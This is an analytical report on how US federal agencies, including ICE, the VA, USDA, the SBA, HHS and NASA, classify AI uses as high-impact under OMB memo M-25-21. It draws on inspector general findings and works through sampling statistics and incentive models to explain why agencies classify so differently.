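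Vought's exemption covers pilots of "a proposed AI use case" that are limited in scale and duration, so it fits poorly with a tool that had been running for months. ICE could still have a good case if it had cut the tool back to a small trial, for example in one field office for 90 days. If agents kept using it as before, ICE had only relabelled it as a pilot. OMB presumes that law enforcement AI is high-impact when it tracks private vehicles over time in public spaces, so ICE should have explained the exemption.

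ICE changed the Hurricane Score's entry before retiring it. In 2024, ICE listed both bias and false positives as sources of error and reported an established process for contesting outcomes. By January 2026, it mentioned only false positives, no longer listed country of origin among the model's demographic features, and answered that the law, operational limits or government-wide guidance ruled out an appeal. OMB had reworded the question about appeals, which might partly explain the new answer. ICE did not explain any of the revisions.

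In the rest of the January entry, ICE reported that it had tested the score, assessed its impact, set up monitoring and trained the operators, and that the chief AI officer had carried out the independent review. It considered a fail-safe not applicable. A missing safeguard therefore doesn't obviously explain why ICE retired the tool. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool hadn't helped as much as ICE intended. ICE had used the score since February 2019, and its retirement doesn't show whether officers reviewed the supervision requirements they had set with its help.

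ICE also retired an AI résumé screener that it had deployed in January 2026. Unfinished safeguards are a more plausible explanation here, since ICE had put off identifying the potential impacts in its January entry. But ICE's hiring and vetting were also under scrutiny at the time, and the tool may have worked badly.

The department filled in the safeguard answers for the one upgrade, the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine, and Bowman praised the entry as one where the inventory "got more honest." The tool went live on June 11, so its safeguards had to be ready by then. The department marked the appeal process as not applicable, and Bowman objected that a screening error could stop someone from traveling or lead to their detention. Vought requires appeals only "when appropriate", so the department might have been able to justify that answer, but it needed to say what a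 traveler can do if the tool is wrong.

ICE's translation tool, built with Microsoft Azure, is the clearest case of a system hidden by its listed stage of development. Officers use it in immigration interviews, and ICE classed it as high-impact. In January, the department listed it as not yet deployed. In July, it listed the tool as deployed, with a start date of June 2025. For about a year, the public record either didn't mention that the tool was in use or listed it as not yet deployed. The high-impact classification was correct throughout, but because the stage was wrong, ICE did not have to publish any of the nine safeguard answers.

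Bowman thought the new entry was a good disclosure, with the vendor, risks and mitigation measures all filled in, but said that ICE had hidden the tool from the public, "intentionally or not". ICE may well have made a clerical error. The Coast Guard seems to have made a similar one with FLIR 280 HD, a high-impact tool for spotting people in distress in the water. The department had listed the tool as a pilot although it had been operational since September 2024, and has now retired it.

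One entry, for AskTSA, disappeared completely. The tool had been in use since December 2024, sorting travelers' queries and summarizing their concerns for human agents. OMB's rules required a "retired" entry for one more year if the Transportation Security Administration stopped using the tool, but allowed the agency to remove the entry if it decided that the tool no longer belonged in the inventory. The department gave no explanation, so readers can't tell which happened.

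### Five ways to avoid the safeguard questions

Each way an agency can stop answering the safeguard questions has legitimate uses, although leaving the fields blank has the fewest. In most cases, the public doesn't have the records needed to tell a legitimate use from an evasion.

| What the agency does | When this is proper | What record would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the class | The output isn't a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect | The old and new class, a reason specific to the use, and a description of what staff do with the output |
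| Returns the use to a pilot | The agency has really limited its scale and duration | The chief AI officer's certification, an end date, the places or people covered, and the safeguards still in force |
| Retires the use | Staff have stopped using the AI | The date of last use and what replaced it |
| Waives a safeguard | The safeguard would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The risk assessment for that system, a public summary, and the yearly recertification |
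| Stays silent | The law protects the information, or the safeguards are in place and only the posting is late | The legal ground for withholding, or safeguard documents dated before the deadline |

OMB requires agencies to publish only some of this. Waivers have the strictest rules, which apply even to uses that an agency lawfully withholds. Agencies don't have to publish the certification for a pilot. The 2025 questionnaire no longer includes the 2024 question about when an agency retired a use, so readers can't tell whether ICE stopped using the Hurricane Score before or after April 3.

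None of the five needs approval from outside the agency. The 2024 extensions did, and they kept the risk label on the system while the agency worked toward compliance. OMB has dropped these extensions, which were generous but were the only way to be late that involved an outside check.

Under the rules, moving an AI use to a lower class takes less paperwork than getting a waiver, and the changes around the deadline fit that incentive. FedScoop's reports on the April deadline and the July update describe five uses that agencies moved out of the high-impact class and one waiver, for a tool that apparently didn't need it. The comparison is limited because some or all of the five may have belonged in a lower class from the start, and agencies may rarely meet the strict conditions for a waiver. But if agencies were mostly keeping the right labels and requesting waivers where a safeguard was unworkable,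 there should be more than one waiver.

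## What inspectors found when they checked classifications

Outsiders usually have to judge a classification from the inventory entry alone. Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside federal agencies, can interview officials, demand documents and observe how staff use a tool. In 2026, inspectors at three agencies examined how officials had classified only a handful of AI uses, which the inspectors already had reason to worry about, but they learned things they could not have learned from the public inventory.

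### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The VA lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. It classed neither as high-impact. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published by the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) in June 2026, describes how clinicians were using them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, inspectors interviewed leaders in the VA's health system and its technology office, and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes.

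The VA had no way to measure how much staff used the tools for clinical work, so the inspectors examined an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts, the instructions users type into a chat tool. The app was on a VA discussion site with 10,997 active users over 90 days. The inspectors judged 79 of the app's 135 prompts to be clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing, and six for other purposes.

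Users had shared the prompts voluntarily, according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*. The prompts show that clinical use was established enough for staff to trade tips about it, but not how common it was. A prompt might have been used once by a single doctor or every day across a hospital.

The VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note for the medical record. The VA classified the tool as rights- and safety-impacting in 2024 and as high-impact in 2025, and applied the safeguards. A clinician can get much the same note, without those safeguards, by giving VA GPT a transcript of the visit.

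VA leaders told the inspectors that using the chat tools was like using a search engine, and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with the results. The inspectors called the analogy flawed. A search engine finds links to websites, while a chat tool turns its sources into new text. It can therefore add a symptom the patient never mentioned or leave out one the patient reported.

VA OIG cites error rates from a 2025 study of AI-written clinical documentation by Elham Asgari and colleagues. They found hallucinations, meaning false content presented as fact, in 1.5% of generated sentences. They rated 44% of these as major because the errors could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about one major hallucination per 150 generated sentences. The AI also left out 3.5% of sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were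 major. The study did not test the VA's tools, whose error rates could be higher or lower.

The inspectors' reply to the analogy shows that there is a risk, but an AI use is high-impact only if its output is also a principal basis for a decision. A VA official had told Nextgov that "clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care. This defense is weak under M-25-21 because human oversight alone does not rule out the high-impact label. It would also apply equally to Ambient AI Scribe. The VA could try to argue that neither way of drafting notes is high-impact, but it is hard to see why only the scribe would be.

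The summaries are more worrying than the notes. A doctor who asks for a note about a visit was there and can correct the draft from memory. But a doctor who asks for a summary of a long patient record and reads nothing else will not notice if it omits a drug allergy, and the summary could well be a principal basis for the prescription.

The VA seems willing to use the high-impact label in general. Nextgov counted 367 uses in the department's 2025 inventory. The VA had classed 215 of them as high-impact, nearly half of all such uses in the federal government. It seems to have left out the chat tools more because it failed to account for software without a fixed purpose than as part of a general effort to avoid safeguards. However, the VA put none of its uses in the "presumed high-impact but determined not" class, so it never had to publish a reason for not classing the chat tools as high-impact.

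### Looking for harm in the patient-safety reports

The inspectors also searched the system in which VA staff report medical errors and close calls. It receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI.

That is little reassurance, because the system had no category for AI and was unlikely to record its part in an error. The official who leads AI work at the VA's National Center for Patient Safety said a safety manager might file an incident under the patient's outcome and never identify the tool involved. For example, if a chat tool had left an allergy out of a summary, the report might describe only a medication error. The VA also had no way to tell which medical records staff had written with AI, so it could not go back and check them.

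The center had asked in 2025 to add AI to the system's list of causes. The VA shares the system with the Defense Health Agency, and the two had not formally decided whether to do so. The VA's AI leaders had not coordinated with the center when they introduced the chat tools. The inspectors considered the gap serious enough to publish a memo in January 2026, before finishing their review. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the VA's health system, had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

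The VA then gave the safety center a seat on an AI assessment subcommittee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. It agreed with two of the inspectors' three final recommendations and agreed in principle with the other, which was to define which clinical uses of the chat tools are allowed and who oversees them. It intends to write guidance by April 2027 that covers testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, training, and penalties for inappropriate use.

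Those plans include several of OMB's minimum practices, but the VA did not promise to reclassify the chat tools. The inspectors recommended that the VA evaluate whether to adapt the scribe's safeguards for these tools, but did not tell it to reclassify them. If the VA keeps to its schedule, clinicians will get the guidance about a year after the April 2026 deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI.

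### One tool, many purposes

OMB's definition depends on what an agency uses an AI output for, so it can cover clinical uses of the chat tools even though, as one VA leader told the inspectors, they "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

Any single label for such a tool will be wrong for some of its uses. A high-impact label would impose safeguards on the 56 of the 135 shared prompts that were not clinical. The VA's choice left all 79 clinical prompts without those safeguards, including any that influenced treatment.

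The inspectors faced the same question about their own use of AI. They used Copilot Chat with standardized, peer-reviewed prompts to review interview transcripts and other evidence, then checked the output against the source material. In an appendix, they state that this use was not high-impact because their teams don't use AI as the principal basis for decisions or actions. This is also self-classification, and readers have to rely on the inspectors' account of the checking. But their explanation covers one purpose and describes what people did with the output, so it is more informative than a label for Copilot as a whole.

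The VA could do something similar for clinical work by treating "drafting clinical notes with a chat tool" as its own use case. It could then test that use and compare the results with the scribe's. But staff can invent a new use in a minute without buying software or asking for approval, so there is no obvious moment to fill in OMB's questionnaire. Two prompts for the same task may also produce different error rates, and the VA neither selected nor tested the prompts that staff shared.

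VA leaders said that giving staff rapid access to the tools mattered more than safeguards they considered impractical. One summarized the federal guidance as telling agencies to minimize unnecessary bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." The inspectors accepted that this was consistent with M-25-21, but noted that the memorandum also requires risk management to be proportionate to the risk.

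The leaders' concern is reasonable up to a point. If the VA banned all clinical use until it had tested every prompt, some clinicians would probably turn to public chatbots that the department had not approved for patient information. The VA may not have been able to foresee every use, but it knew about the ones it taught through its regular online training on generative AI in health care and the instructions it shared for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT.

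### Eight uses at the Department of Agriculture

In May 2026, the inspector general at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) published *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*. The inspection mainly covered security, but it included a small test of how the department decided which AI uses were high-impact.

The inspectors read the descriptions of the 82 operational uses in the department's 2024 inventory and chose eight that seemed to meet OMB's definition of high-impact AI. They then asked the Office of the Chief Information Officer for documents showing whether each was high-impact. They found that the office "had not performed or documented its reviews as required."

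The inspectors did not judge whether the eight uses were in the wrong class, and they don't name the uses. Officials might have considered some of them carefully and kept no record, or nobody might have considered them at all. Either way, the department could not show an auditor how it had applied the definition to the uses that seemed most likely to meet it.

The inspectors also could not verify that the inventory was complete and accurate, because USDA relied solely on asking staff once a year to report their own AI uses. They warned that this method could create a false sense of security and contribute to "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval from the technology office. In the same report, they still marked USDA as compliant with OMB's requirement to publish an inventory every year.

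A separate security process might have caught some of the problems. USDA requires every information system to have an authorization to operate, which means a senior official must review the system's documents and accept its risks before anyone uses it. The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 uses went into operation without this authorization and did not appear in the department's security database. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, so only seven of the 82, or about 9%, had both the authorization and the paperwork.

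A missing authorization is a security failure and doesn't show that a use is high-impact. But it means that, for most of USDA's AI, no senior official had reviewed the system's security documents before it went live. A reviewer might have noticed that a tool affected people's benefits or safety, even if the office running it had not.

USDA agreed to all four recommendations. It planned to require an impact assessment for every AI use by September 30, 2026, and to classify each use based on the results. This reverses the order in OMB's rules, which require the assessment only after an agency has classified a use as high-impact.

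The department also promised, by June 30, a checklist for all technology purchases. The chief AI officer or a delegate would approve or deny each submission after checking, among other things, that the use was in the inventory and that someone had determined its impact. The checklist should help with new products, but it would not catch a risky new use that an employee finds for a chat tool the department already owns.

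### The loan-fraud pilot at the Small Business Administration

Unlike USDA's inspector general, the SBA's gave an opinion on a particular use. In January 2026, the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but it did not list the pilot in its inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) quotes the inspector general's September advisory: "OIG believes this falls under OMB's definition of a high-impact use". SBA managers told the inspectors that the pilot did not qualify as high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

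The omission may be innocent. The SBA (2026) labeled its inventory as the one for 2025, so officials could have assumed that a project from January 2026 belonged in the next year's list, although the page was last updated on March 12, 2026. The project's pilot status would not justify leaving it out, because agencies must also report uses they are still piloting, as FedScoop noted in its coverage of GAO's audit of the SBA.

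The dispute over the classification matters more because a fraud finding has severe consequences. The SBA (2026) announced in July it was expanding its work with Palantir, whose software would flag anomalies, look for signs of coordinated schemes and speed up investigative leads. The same news release says the agency had suspended more than 150,000 pandemic borrowers in five states over suspected fraud. Suspended borrowers can no longer get small business or disaster loans from the SBA, and they lose access to other programs, including a federal contracting program. The agency had also referred more than 560,000 suspected fraudulent borrowers to the Treasury for collection.

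The SBA does not say that Palantir's software selected any of these people, and some of the suspensions may have come from other methods. But a flag from the software could contribute to a decision to suspend a borrower. OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes includes fraud detection for critical federal services and benefits. Managers could argue that investigators independently establish the facts behind every flag before anyone loses access to a loan. At one hour per borrower, checking 150,000 suspensions would take about 72 years of full-time work. A large team could do that in months, but the SBA would need to show that it had the staff and that they did the checking.

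Unless there is such a review, the inspector general has the better argument. If the SBA suspends a borrower mainly because the model flagged a loan, the model's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect. The pilot's small size would not change this, because a use covered by the pilot exemption is still high-impact. The exemption also becomes harder to justify as the SBA expands the program.

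The inspector general found that the SBA had not convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses when the managers rejected the label. The SBA agreed to all six recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies such uses. As Bracken describes them, none requires the agency to reclassify the Palantir pilot that prompted the criticism, even though the inspector general disagrees with its classification.

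### Audits at Homeland Security and the IRS

Auditors have examined Homeland Security's inventory several times, but the audits described here tested its accuracy or completeness, not its risk classes.

In February 2024, GAO checked Homeland Security's two inventory entries for AI in cybersecurity and learned from officials that one wasn't AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them to the inventory, but it did not confirm that they described AI. Including a system by mistake was probably harmless, but it showed that an entry could pass review with a basic fact wrong.

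GAO closed its recommendation on this point after the department wrote new guidance in October 2024. Each part of the department now has an inventory manager, who is responsible for the accuracy of its entries and must consult people who know how each AI use works. A lead official for the whole department then reviews the submissions.

A few months later, the department's inspector general was still critical. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the finding that Homeland Security and its components had no "formalized process to identify, review, and validate data" in their required AI reporting. The inspectors may have done much of their work before the new guidance came out, so this finding doesn't show that the guidance failed. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that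 the inspectors identified 20 areas for improvement. They recommended, among other things, that the department's components use its existing process for identifying, assessing and tracking AI uses. Homeland Security agreed with the findings.

GAO reviewed the inventory again in February 2026 and found that DHS's January 2026 version contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. This check helps find missing information, but a completed field can still be false, as was the stage of development that the same inventory listed for ICE's translation tool.

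GAO (2026) had already found the IRS's AI inventory incomplete when auditors found gaps in the work that should follow classification. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters found that the IRS tracked data-quality checks for high-impact models inconsistently. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) adds that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses.

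### Why these cases give no error rate

These findings don't establish that agencies get most of their classifications wrong, because the inspectors looked where they expected problems. USDA's inspectors picked eight uses that looked high-impact, the VA's started from a concern about patient safety, and the SBA's singled out a fraud model.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 uses in the lowest risk class and 20 of them belong in the highest. An inspector reads all the descriptions, picks the eight most alarming, and finds that six are misclassified. The error rate is 75% among the selected uses but 2% across the whole class. Picking this way is a good use of the inspector's time, since eight random picks would probably have turned up no errors, but the 75% rate doesn't apply to the other 992 uses.

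Selecting entries that look suspicious can also make an agency look better than it is, because an inspector who relies on written descriptions may miss a risky tool that its owner described blandly. The USDA inspection produced no count of misclassified systems to extrapolate from, because the inspectors found missing reviews but did not determine how the systems should have been classified.

### What a random sample would show

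Estimating how often agencies put high-impact systems in a lower class would require checking how staff use each system in a random sample of entries from outside the top class. The 2025 inventory has 3,166 such entries, rounded here to 3,000 to simplify the arithmetic.

Suppose reviewers draw 300 entries and find that every one is in the right class. Some of the other 2,700 could still be wrong. If a share p of all the entries is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 without hitting a single error is (1 − p)^300:

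- If 0.5% are wrong (15 entries in 3,000), the chance is about 22%, so a clean sample would be unsurprising.
- If 1% are wrong (30 entries), the chance is about 4.9%.
- If 2% are wrong (60 entries), the chance is about 0.2%.

A clean sample would therefore put the 95% upper bound just under 1%, or about 30 misclassified systems in 3,000. In other words, if the true number were any higher, reviewers would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. (The formula treats each draw as independent. Because the sample covers a tenth of the list, the exact bound is slightly lower, at 28.)

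Now suppose the reviewers find six errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 6 ÷ 300, or 2%, which means about 60 misclassified systems in 3,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 4.3%, or from about 22 systems to 129.

Even a 2% error rate would matter because the lower classes are so large. If all 445 uses in the top class belong there, another 60 would bring the true total to 505, and agencies would have missed about 12% of their high-impact systems. At the interval's limits of 22 and 129 missed uses, the share would be 5% and 22%.

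With a simple random sample, reviewers would also spend much of their time on entries that are very unlikely to be risky. About 40 of the 300 would come from NASA alone, many of them research tools. Reviewers could instead draw more heavily from law enforcement, health care and benefits, as long as they weighted the results. If 500 of the 3,000 entries came from those areas, reviewers could draw 150 from them and 150 from the other 2,500. If they found six errors in the first group and none in the second, the estimate would be 4% of 500, or 20 systems. Treating the two groups as one simple sample would give 60, three times too many. The drawback is a less precise estimate for the larger group, where up to about 50 systems could still be misclassified even though reviewers found no errors in the sample.

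These figures all assume that reviewers recognize every misclassified system they check. If they caught only half, a sample with no detected errors would be compatible with about 60 errors in 3,000 instead of 30. Having two reviewers classify each use independently would at least show how often they disagree about "principal basis".

USDA's missing records suggest that reviewers might be unable to classify some of the 300 uses, say 30, because nobody had written down what staff do with the output. If they found no errors among the other 270, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Counting the 30 as correct would reward agencies for keeping poor records, so reviewers would have to report them separately. They would also need another way to find systems missing from the inventory, like the SBA's Palantir pilot.

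## Why agencies classify so differently

Nobody has drawn such a sample, so outsiders have to look for other signs of misclassification. The most obvious is how much the share of uses labeled high-impact differs between agencies. In 2025, it was 59% at the VA, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at Homeland Security, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands out*. HHS labeled two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, and NASA labeled one of its 425.

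The VA, Justice and Homeland Security reported about a quarter of all entries but about 86% of the high-impact ones. They also led in 2024, under the Biden administration's labels, so whatever sets them apart from other agencies predates M-25-21.

### What NASA does to the average

Without NASA, the government-wide share of risky uses fell 2.7 percentage points, from 16.6% in 2024 to 13.9% in 2025, compared with 4.1 points when NASA is included. NASA's new entries therefore explain a little over a third of the decline. The 2024 figure assumes that none of NASA's few entries that year had a risk label.

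An agency's share of risky systems also depends on how finely it divides its uses. Federal employees told Brookings that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as separate uses, occasionally more than once, while others did not list them at all. If an agency has 50 risky systems, its share is 50% if it lists 100 uses and 12.5% if it lists 400.

### Four explanations

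Counting habits can't account for a range from under 1% to 59%. Four other explanations might, and each would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What the inventories should show if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Different missions and stages of development | Agencies that treat patients or enforce laws have high shares, research agencies have low ones, and agencies with similar work look alike |
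| Different readings of the definition | Offices put similar tools in different classes, with errors in both directions |
| Thin staff and skills | Blanks, stock answers and inconsistencies, even on questions that have nothing to do with safeguards |
| An incentive to avoid safeguards | Errors mostly toward the lower class, especially where safeguards are costly or a deadline is close |

More than one can be true of the same agency.

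### Missions and stages of development

Agencies' missions explain much of the difference. Brookings counted 166 health and medical uses at the VA, 170 law enforcement uses at Justice and 86 at Homeland Security. The VA had more high-impact uses than health uses, while Justice and Homeland Security each had about two-thirds as many high-impact uses as law enforcement uses.

HHS does not fit the pattern, with 89 health and medical uses and two high-impact ones. The comparison is rough, because the high-impact uses need not be the health ones and agencies often left the topic blank. HHS also does different work from the VA, much of it research, drug regulation and insurance, and a model that sorts scientific papers counts as health AI even though it isn't used in patient care. But HHS treats patients too, through the Indian Health Service. Both of its high-impact uses check identity, one for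 adults who want to care for unaccompanied children and the other at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, and neither diagnoses or treats anyone. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop she was surprised not to see more high-impact uses, since OMB's rules have "a category in high-impact built for them."

NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of the agency's AI in research rather than operations. NASA also describes many of the activities it submitted as "in formulation or still in development." Dooren said the agency had completed an impact assessment for every use, including three that first looked high-impact but turned out not to meet the criteria.

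This is believable. OMB doesn't require impact assessments for uses in the lower classes, and an agency trying to hide risky systems would be unlikely to volunteer 400 more entries. Still, being at an early stage of development doesn't by itself keep a tool out of the top class. When the VA published its inventory, more than half of its 215 high-impact uses were either not yet deployed or no longer deployed. Both of HHS's high-impact uses were in pre-deployment.

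Agencies seem to disagree about when to classify an AI system. OMB's definition is in the present tense, so an official can argue that an unfinished tool isn't yet the basis for anything. But the minimum practices include testing and an impact assessment before deployment, which are hard to schedule unless the agency already knows the system's class. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell when in a purchase the assessments are due. NASA's explanation is therefore convincing for research that will stay in the laboratory, but less so for a tool intended for a spacecraft.

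The listed stage can also be misleading. HHS listed its identity-proofing tool as pre-deployment, although a contractor began using it in 2024, according to the same entry.

### Different readings within one department

Brookings found that offices in the same department disagree about similar tools, so mission doesn't explain everything. Within Homeland Security, ICE moved uses out of the top class when their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept such uses in the top class while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. Both agencies have exceptions, including ICE's Hurricane Score and the border agency's facial matching at check-in. But they share a department and a chief AI officer, so the contrast is hard to attribute to different rules.

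Small changes in wording may explain some of the misclassification. Brookings itself paraphrases OMB's "a principal basis" as "the principal basis", and border officials wrote about a "sole basis". Both standards are harder to meet than OMB's.

Such disagreements are likely over triage tools, which sort cases. The Social Security Administration, for example, has one model that picks out disability claims likely to succeed quickly and two that flag claims likely to contain an error. Das and colleagues found that agencies had classed almost half of the triage tools in the 2025 inventory as high-impact. Some of that split must reflect differences in how staff use the tools, but some probably comes from officials disagreeing about whether choosing which file to open first counts as a decision.

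Even the VA, which labels more systems high-impact than any other agency, is inconsistent. It classified its two Vivid ultrasound entries differently and put a third ultrasound machine, the GE Logiq E10, in the lowest class.

HHS cited "principal basis" for the family-separation tool, but disputes over that phrase explain less of the department's classification than its critics suggest. HHS put only 13 uses in the class "presumed high-impact but determined not". If it had classed all 13 as high-impact, the high-impact share of its inventory would still be about 3%. Most of the gap arose earlier, when officials decided which uses were on OMB's list. They may have applied a narrow reading then too, since the rules let them do so without writing anything down.

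### Staff, skills and procedures

Classifying a tool takes someone who understands both the software and the work it supports, and agencies have few such people. Brookings found just over 1,600 federal job postings since 2016 that mentioned AI skills, out of more than 56,000 technical postings. At least a quarter of the AI postings dated from 2024 or later, which meant that many of the people hired were still on probation, and easy to dismiss, when the government cut its workforce in 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that Homeland Security's inspector general blamed weak governance structures and a lack of resources for the department's poor execution of its AI strategy. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026) also cites unclear requirements and ideological pressure.

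The best evidence for this explanation is how the Department of the Interior answered a question that didn't affect safeguards. The 2024 and 2025 inventories both asked whether a use had a security authorization to operate. Das and colleagues found that the department answered yes for 75.4% of its uses in 2024 and no for 88.4% in 2025, and that 52 of the uses they had matched across the two years switched from yes to no. The new answers didn't free the department from any requirement and, if anything, made it look worse, so somebody probably read the question differently. If a department can reverse its answers to a yes-or-no question about paperwork, agencies can differ widely over "principal basis" without acting in bad faith.

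The problem also predates the risk classes. Stanford HAI (2025) describes the implementation of earlier federal AI mandates as weak and inconsistent, even though those mandates gave agencies no risk classes to avoid.

Agencies had to explain their procedures in compliance plans due on September 30, 2025. OMB required them to publish the plans, according to instructions reproduced in the plan from CSOSA (2025), the agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans. For nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies, it found neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was also due.

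The plans that agencies did publish describe very different procedures. Under the Department of Labor's *Compliance Plan Office of Management and Budget Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the chief AI officer's staff analyze each use with the office that owns it, then review their findings with other offices, including civil rights, privacy and legal. If the owning office and the chief AI officer's staff can't agree, the use doesn't go ahead. When the chief AI officer's staff helped build a tool, an outside auditor checks compliance.

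The Department of Commerce's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) relies mainly on one official, the chief information officer, who is also the chief AI officer and approves every use. The department had not yet issued its own definition of high-impact AI and was still considering criteria to add to OMB's. In HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the department said it expected to develop "clear metrics to evaluate potential high-impact use" during the following year. The plan's section on presumed high-impact AI covers waivers and pauses but not how an official would decide that a listed use falls outside the definition.

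| Department | Procedure as of September 2025 | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Review by several offices, with agreement required | One high-impact use |
| Energy | A cross-department working group and its checklist | Several uses in a lower class whose impact "has not been determined" |
| Commerce | Approval by one official, with extra criteria undecided | No risk category |
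| HHS | Metrics still to come | Two high-impact uses out of nearly 450 |

The Department of Transportation had one of the more elaborate systems, with a committee that advises on safety, rights and security, and a mandatory database that records each determination.

A careful procedure can produce few high-impact labels, as it did at Labor, which had only one. Publishing a plan also doesn't guarantee that an agency will carry it out. Commerce wrote that its internal inventory requires a risk classification for each use, then published an inventory without these classifications. HHS had less than three months between publishing its plan and the deadline for submitting its inventory. If it hadn't finished its metrics by then, its divisions had to classify hundreds of uses without them.

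### The incentive to choose the lower class

A simple model shows why an official might prefer the lower class. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, p the chance that someone detects a wrong class, and F the penalty if they do. An official who cares only about these costs gains from the lower class when:

C > p × F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards would take an office 300 hours and that an auditor has a 5% chance of catching a wrong label. If caught, the office must do the 300 hours of work and spend another 100 answering the auditor. The expected penalty for a wrong label is 0.05 × 400, or 20 hours, compared with 300 hours for complying from the start. At a 5% chance of being caught, complying would take less expected time only if the penalty exceeded 6,000 hours, about three years of one person's work. If the penalty stayed at 400 hours, auditors would have to catch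 more than three in four wrong labels.

If the only penalty is having to do the skipped work later, F equals C. An agency can then expect less work if it chooses the lower class, unless detection is certain.

The model leaves out what an office gains from the safeguards. If early testing would save 290 hours of later repairs, complying would take a net 10 hours. That is less than the expected penalty of 20 hours, so the higher class would be the better choice. Officials may also want to protect patients or prisoners, or fear being blamed if a tool hurts someone.

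The incentive doesn't require anyone to lie, either. In borderline cases, an auditor can rarely prove the lower class wrong, so p is close to zero. An overworked official who sincerely finds the less burdensome classification more convincing behaves just as the model predicts.

Some of the pressure to give uses a low label comes from government-wide policy and agency leaders. M-25-21 gives the chief AI officer two jobs that conflict: promoting AI and overseeing the process that decides which uses need safeguards. OPM's hiring memo and the VA leaders' complaints about bureaucracy add to the pressure. The VA's chief AI officer, Charles Worthington, promised both to help staff meet the new requirements and to speed up promising uses, in an internal message published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organization. His department then reported more high-impact uses than any other, so the conflict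 doesn't always lead to a low label.

### What happens to an agency that gets it wrong

The published rules provide few consequences for misclassifying a system. OMB's 2025 instructions set duties and deadlines but specify no penalty for a wrong class, and the inventory section of the 2022 act specifies none either. An official who knowingly lied could in principle be prosecuted under the general law against false statements to the government, but a debatable reading of "principal basis" is very different from a knowing lie.

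The only serious sanction in M-25-21 is having to stop using the AI, and it applies only to high-impact tools, the top class. Agencies repeated this sanction in their plans. HHS promised to stop using high-impact tools that missed the April 2026 deadline, and the Department of Commerce can revoke a system's authorization and shut it down immediately. An office that correctly labels a tool high-impact therefore risks losing it if the safeguards are late. Labeling the tool too low avoids that risk unless someone challenges the label.

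In practice, auditors issue recommendations. GAO made 35 to 19 agencies in its 2023 review, but it has no power to enforce them. The inspectors general at the VA, USDA and SBA also made recommendations, none of which ordered an agency to reclassify a system. Bad publicity is a kind of penalty, but HHS seems not to have responded to it. Missing a public deadline carries no obvious penalty, and FedScoop reported no consequences for the agencies whose compliance plans it couldn't find.

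### The cost of too many high-impact labels

A harsh penalty for labels that are too low would push officials to set them too high. OMB reminds agencies that safeguards should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk", and there are good reasons for this besides saving money.

Labeling harmless tools as risky can let more faulty ones into use, because reviewers have limited time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 2,000 hours to review 20 risky tools, five of which have a serious fault. At 100 hours per tool, reviewers find four of the five faults. If nervous officials also label 60 harmless tools as risky, each tool gets 25 hours and reviewers find only two faults, so two more faulty tools go into use.

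Delay can also hurt people, since every month spent on paperwork for the family-separation tool would be another month of the old, inconsistent tracking. Brookings found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known stage were still in development or in a pilot, and it lists a risk-averse culture among the obstacles, but it doesn't show that high-impact labels caused the delays. The Copilot entries at Oak Ridge, which the Department of Energy corrected, are the closest in the record to a clear case of over-classification.

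Nobody has measured how common this error is. The VA's 59% could include many devices that don't need the full safeguards, and HHS's count of two uses could omit many that need them.

### Which explanation fits which agency

NASA has the best-supported innocent explanation for its low share of high-impact systems, because the number of systems it reported jumped when it began to include research. A good test of this explanation will be whether NASA labels those projects high-impact as they move into operations.

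The VA classifies a high share of its AI systems as risky mostly because of its mission and its habit of labeling tools early. An incentive to avoid safeguards explains little of that share.

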